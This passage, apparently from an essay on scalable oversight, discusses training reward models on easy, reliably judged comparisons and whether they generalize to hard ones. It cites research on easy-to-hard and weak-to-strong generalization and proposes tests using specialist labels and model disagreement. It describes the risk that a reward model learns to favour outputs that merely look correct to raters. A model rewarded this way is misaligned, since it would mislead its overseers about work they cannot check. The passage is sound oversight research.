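The remaining option is to train only on comparisons that raters judge well and hope that the reward model learns a rule that also works on harder ones. Any information about the hard pairs then comes from pre-training, since this method adds no new observations of them. The model may already have learned the concept of a secure program or a valid proof, in which case the easy labels only need to indicate which concept the developer wants.

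Research on easy-to-hard generalization is somewhat encouraging. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase et al., 2024) found that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Labels for hard questions can also contain more mistakes and cost more to collect, so easy questions can be the better choice for training.

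Weak supervision may work less well for learning preferences than for other tasks. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones. With a modified training method, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. But strong models recovered much less of their ability when trained as reward models. This setup differs from training on easy pairs with reliable labels, because the weak model's labels covered the whole task and contained errors.

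The main difficulty is that easy pairs can fit more than one rule. On short programs, "prefer the correct one" and "prefer the one that looks correct to a rater" may always give the same answer. The two rules give different answers on long programs with hidden flaws, where the developer has no labels to show which rule the reward model learned. More easy pairs will help only if some of them distinguish the two rules, for instance by pairing a clumsy but correct program with a polished one whose error raters can confirm.

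The transfer in *The Tasteful Agent* is encouraging but doesn't settle whether a model can be supervised when raters cannot see which response is better. Its test tasks were new but no harder than the training tasks, and they came from the same software projects. The training labels also came from outcomes rather than from what looked right to a rater.

A more direct test would use pairs that only specialists can judge. The developer would train a reward model on pairs that ordinary raters judge reliably, then compare its rankings of the harder pairs with the specialists' labels. A reward model that fails this test shouldn't be used to supervise work that even specialists can't judge. Passing would be only limited reassurance, because the hardest pairs may differ in kind from the ones specialists can check.

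When even specialists can't judge the hard pairs, a developer can train two reward models on the same easy pairs, starting from different base models, and compare their choices on the hard ones. If the models agree on easy pairs but choose different winners on 20% of the hard ones, the easy labels haven't determined a single rule. If none of the hard pairs is a tie, one model is wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate on the hard pairs is at least 10%. The developer can also group pairs by how long a careful specialist needs to judge them, such as one minute, ten minutes and an hour, and measure the models' accuracy on each group. If accuracy falls steadily as judging time increases, it will probably fall further on pairs that nobody can judge.
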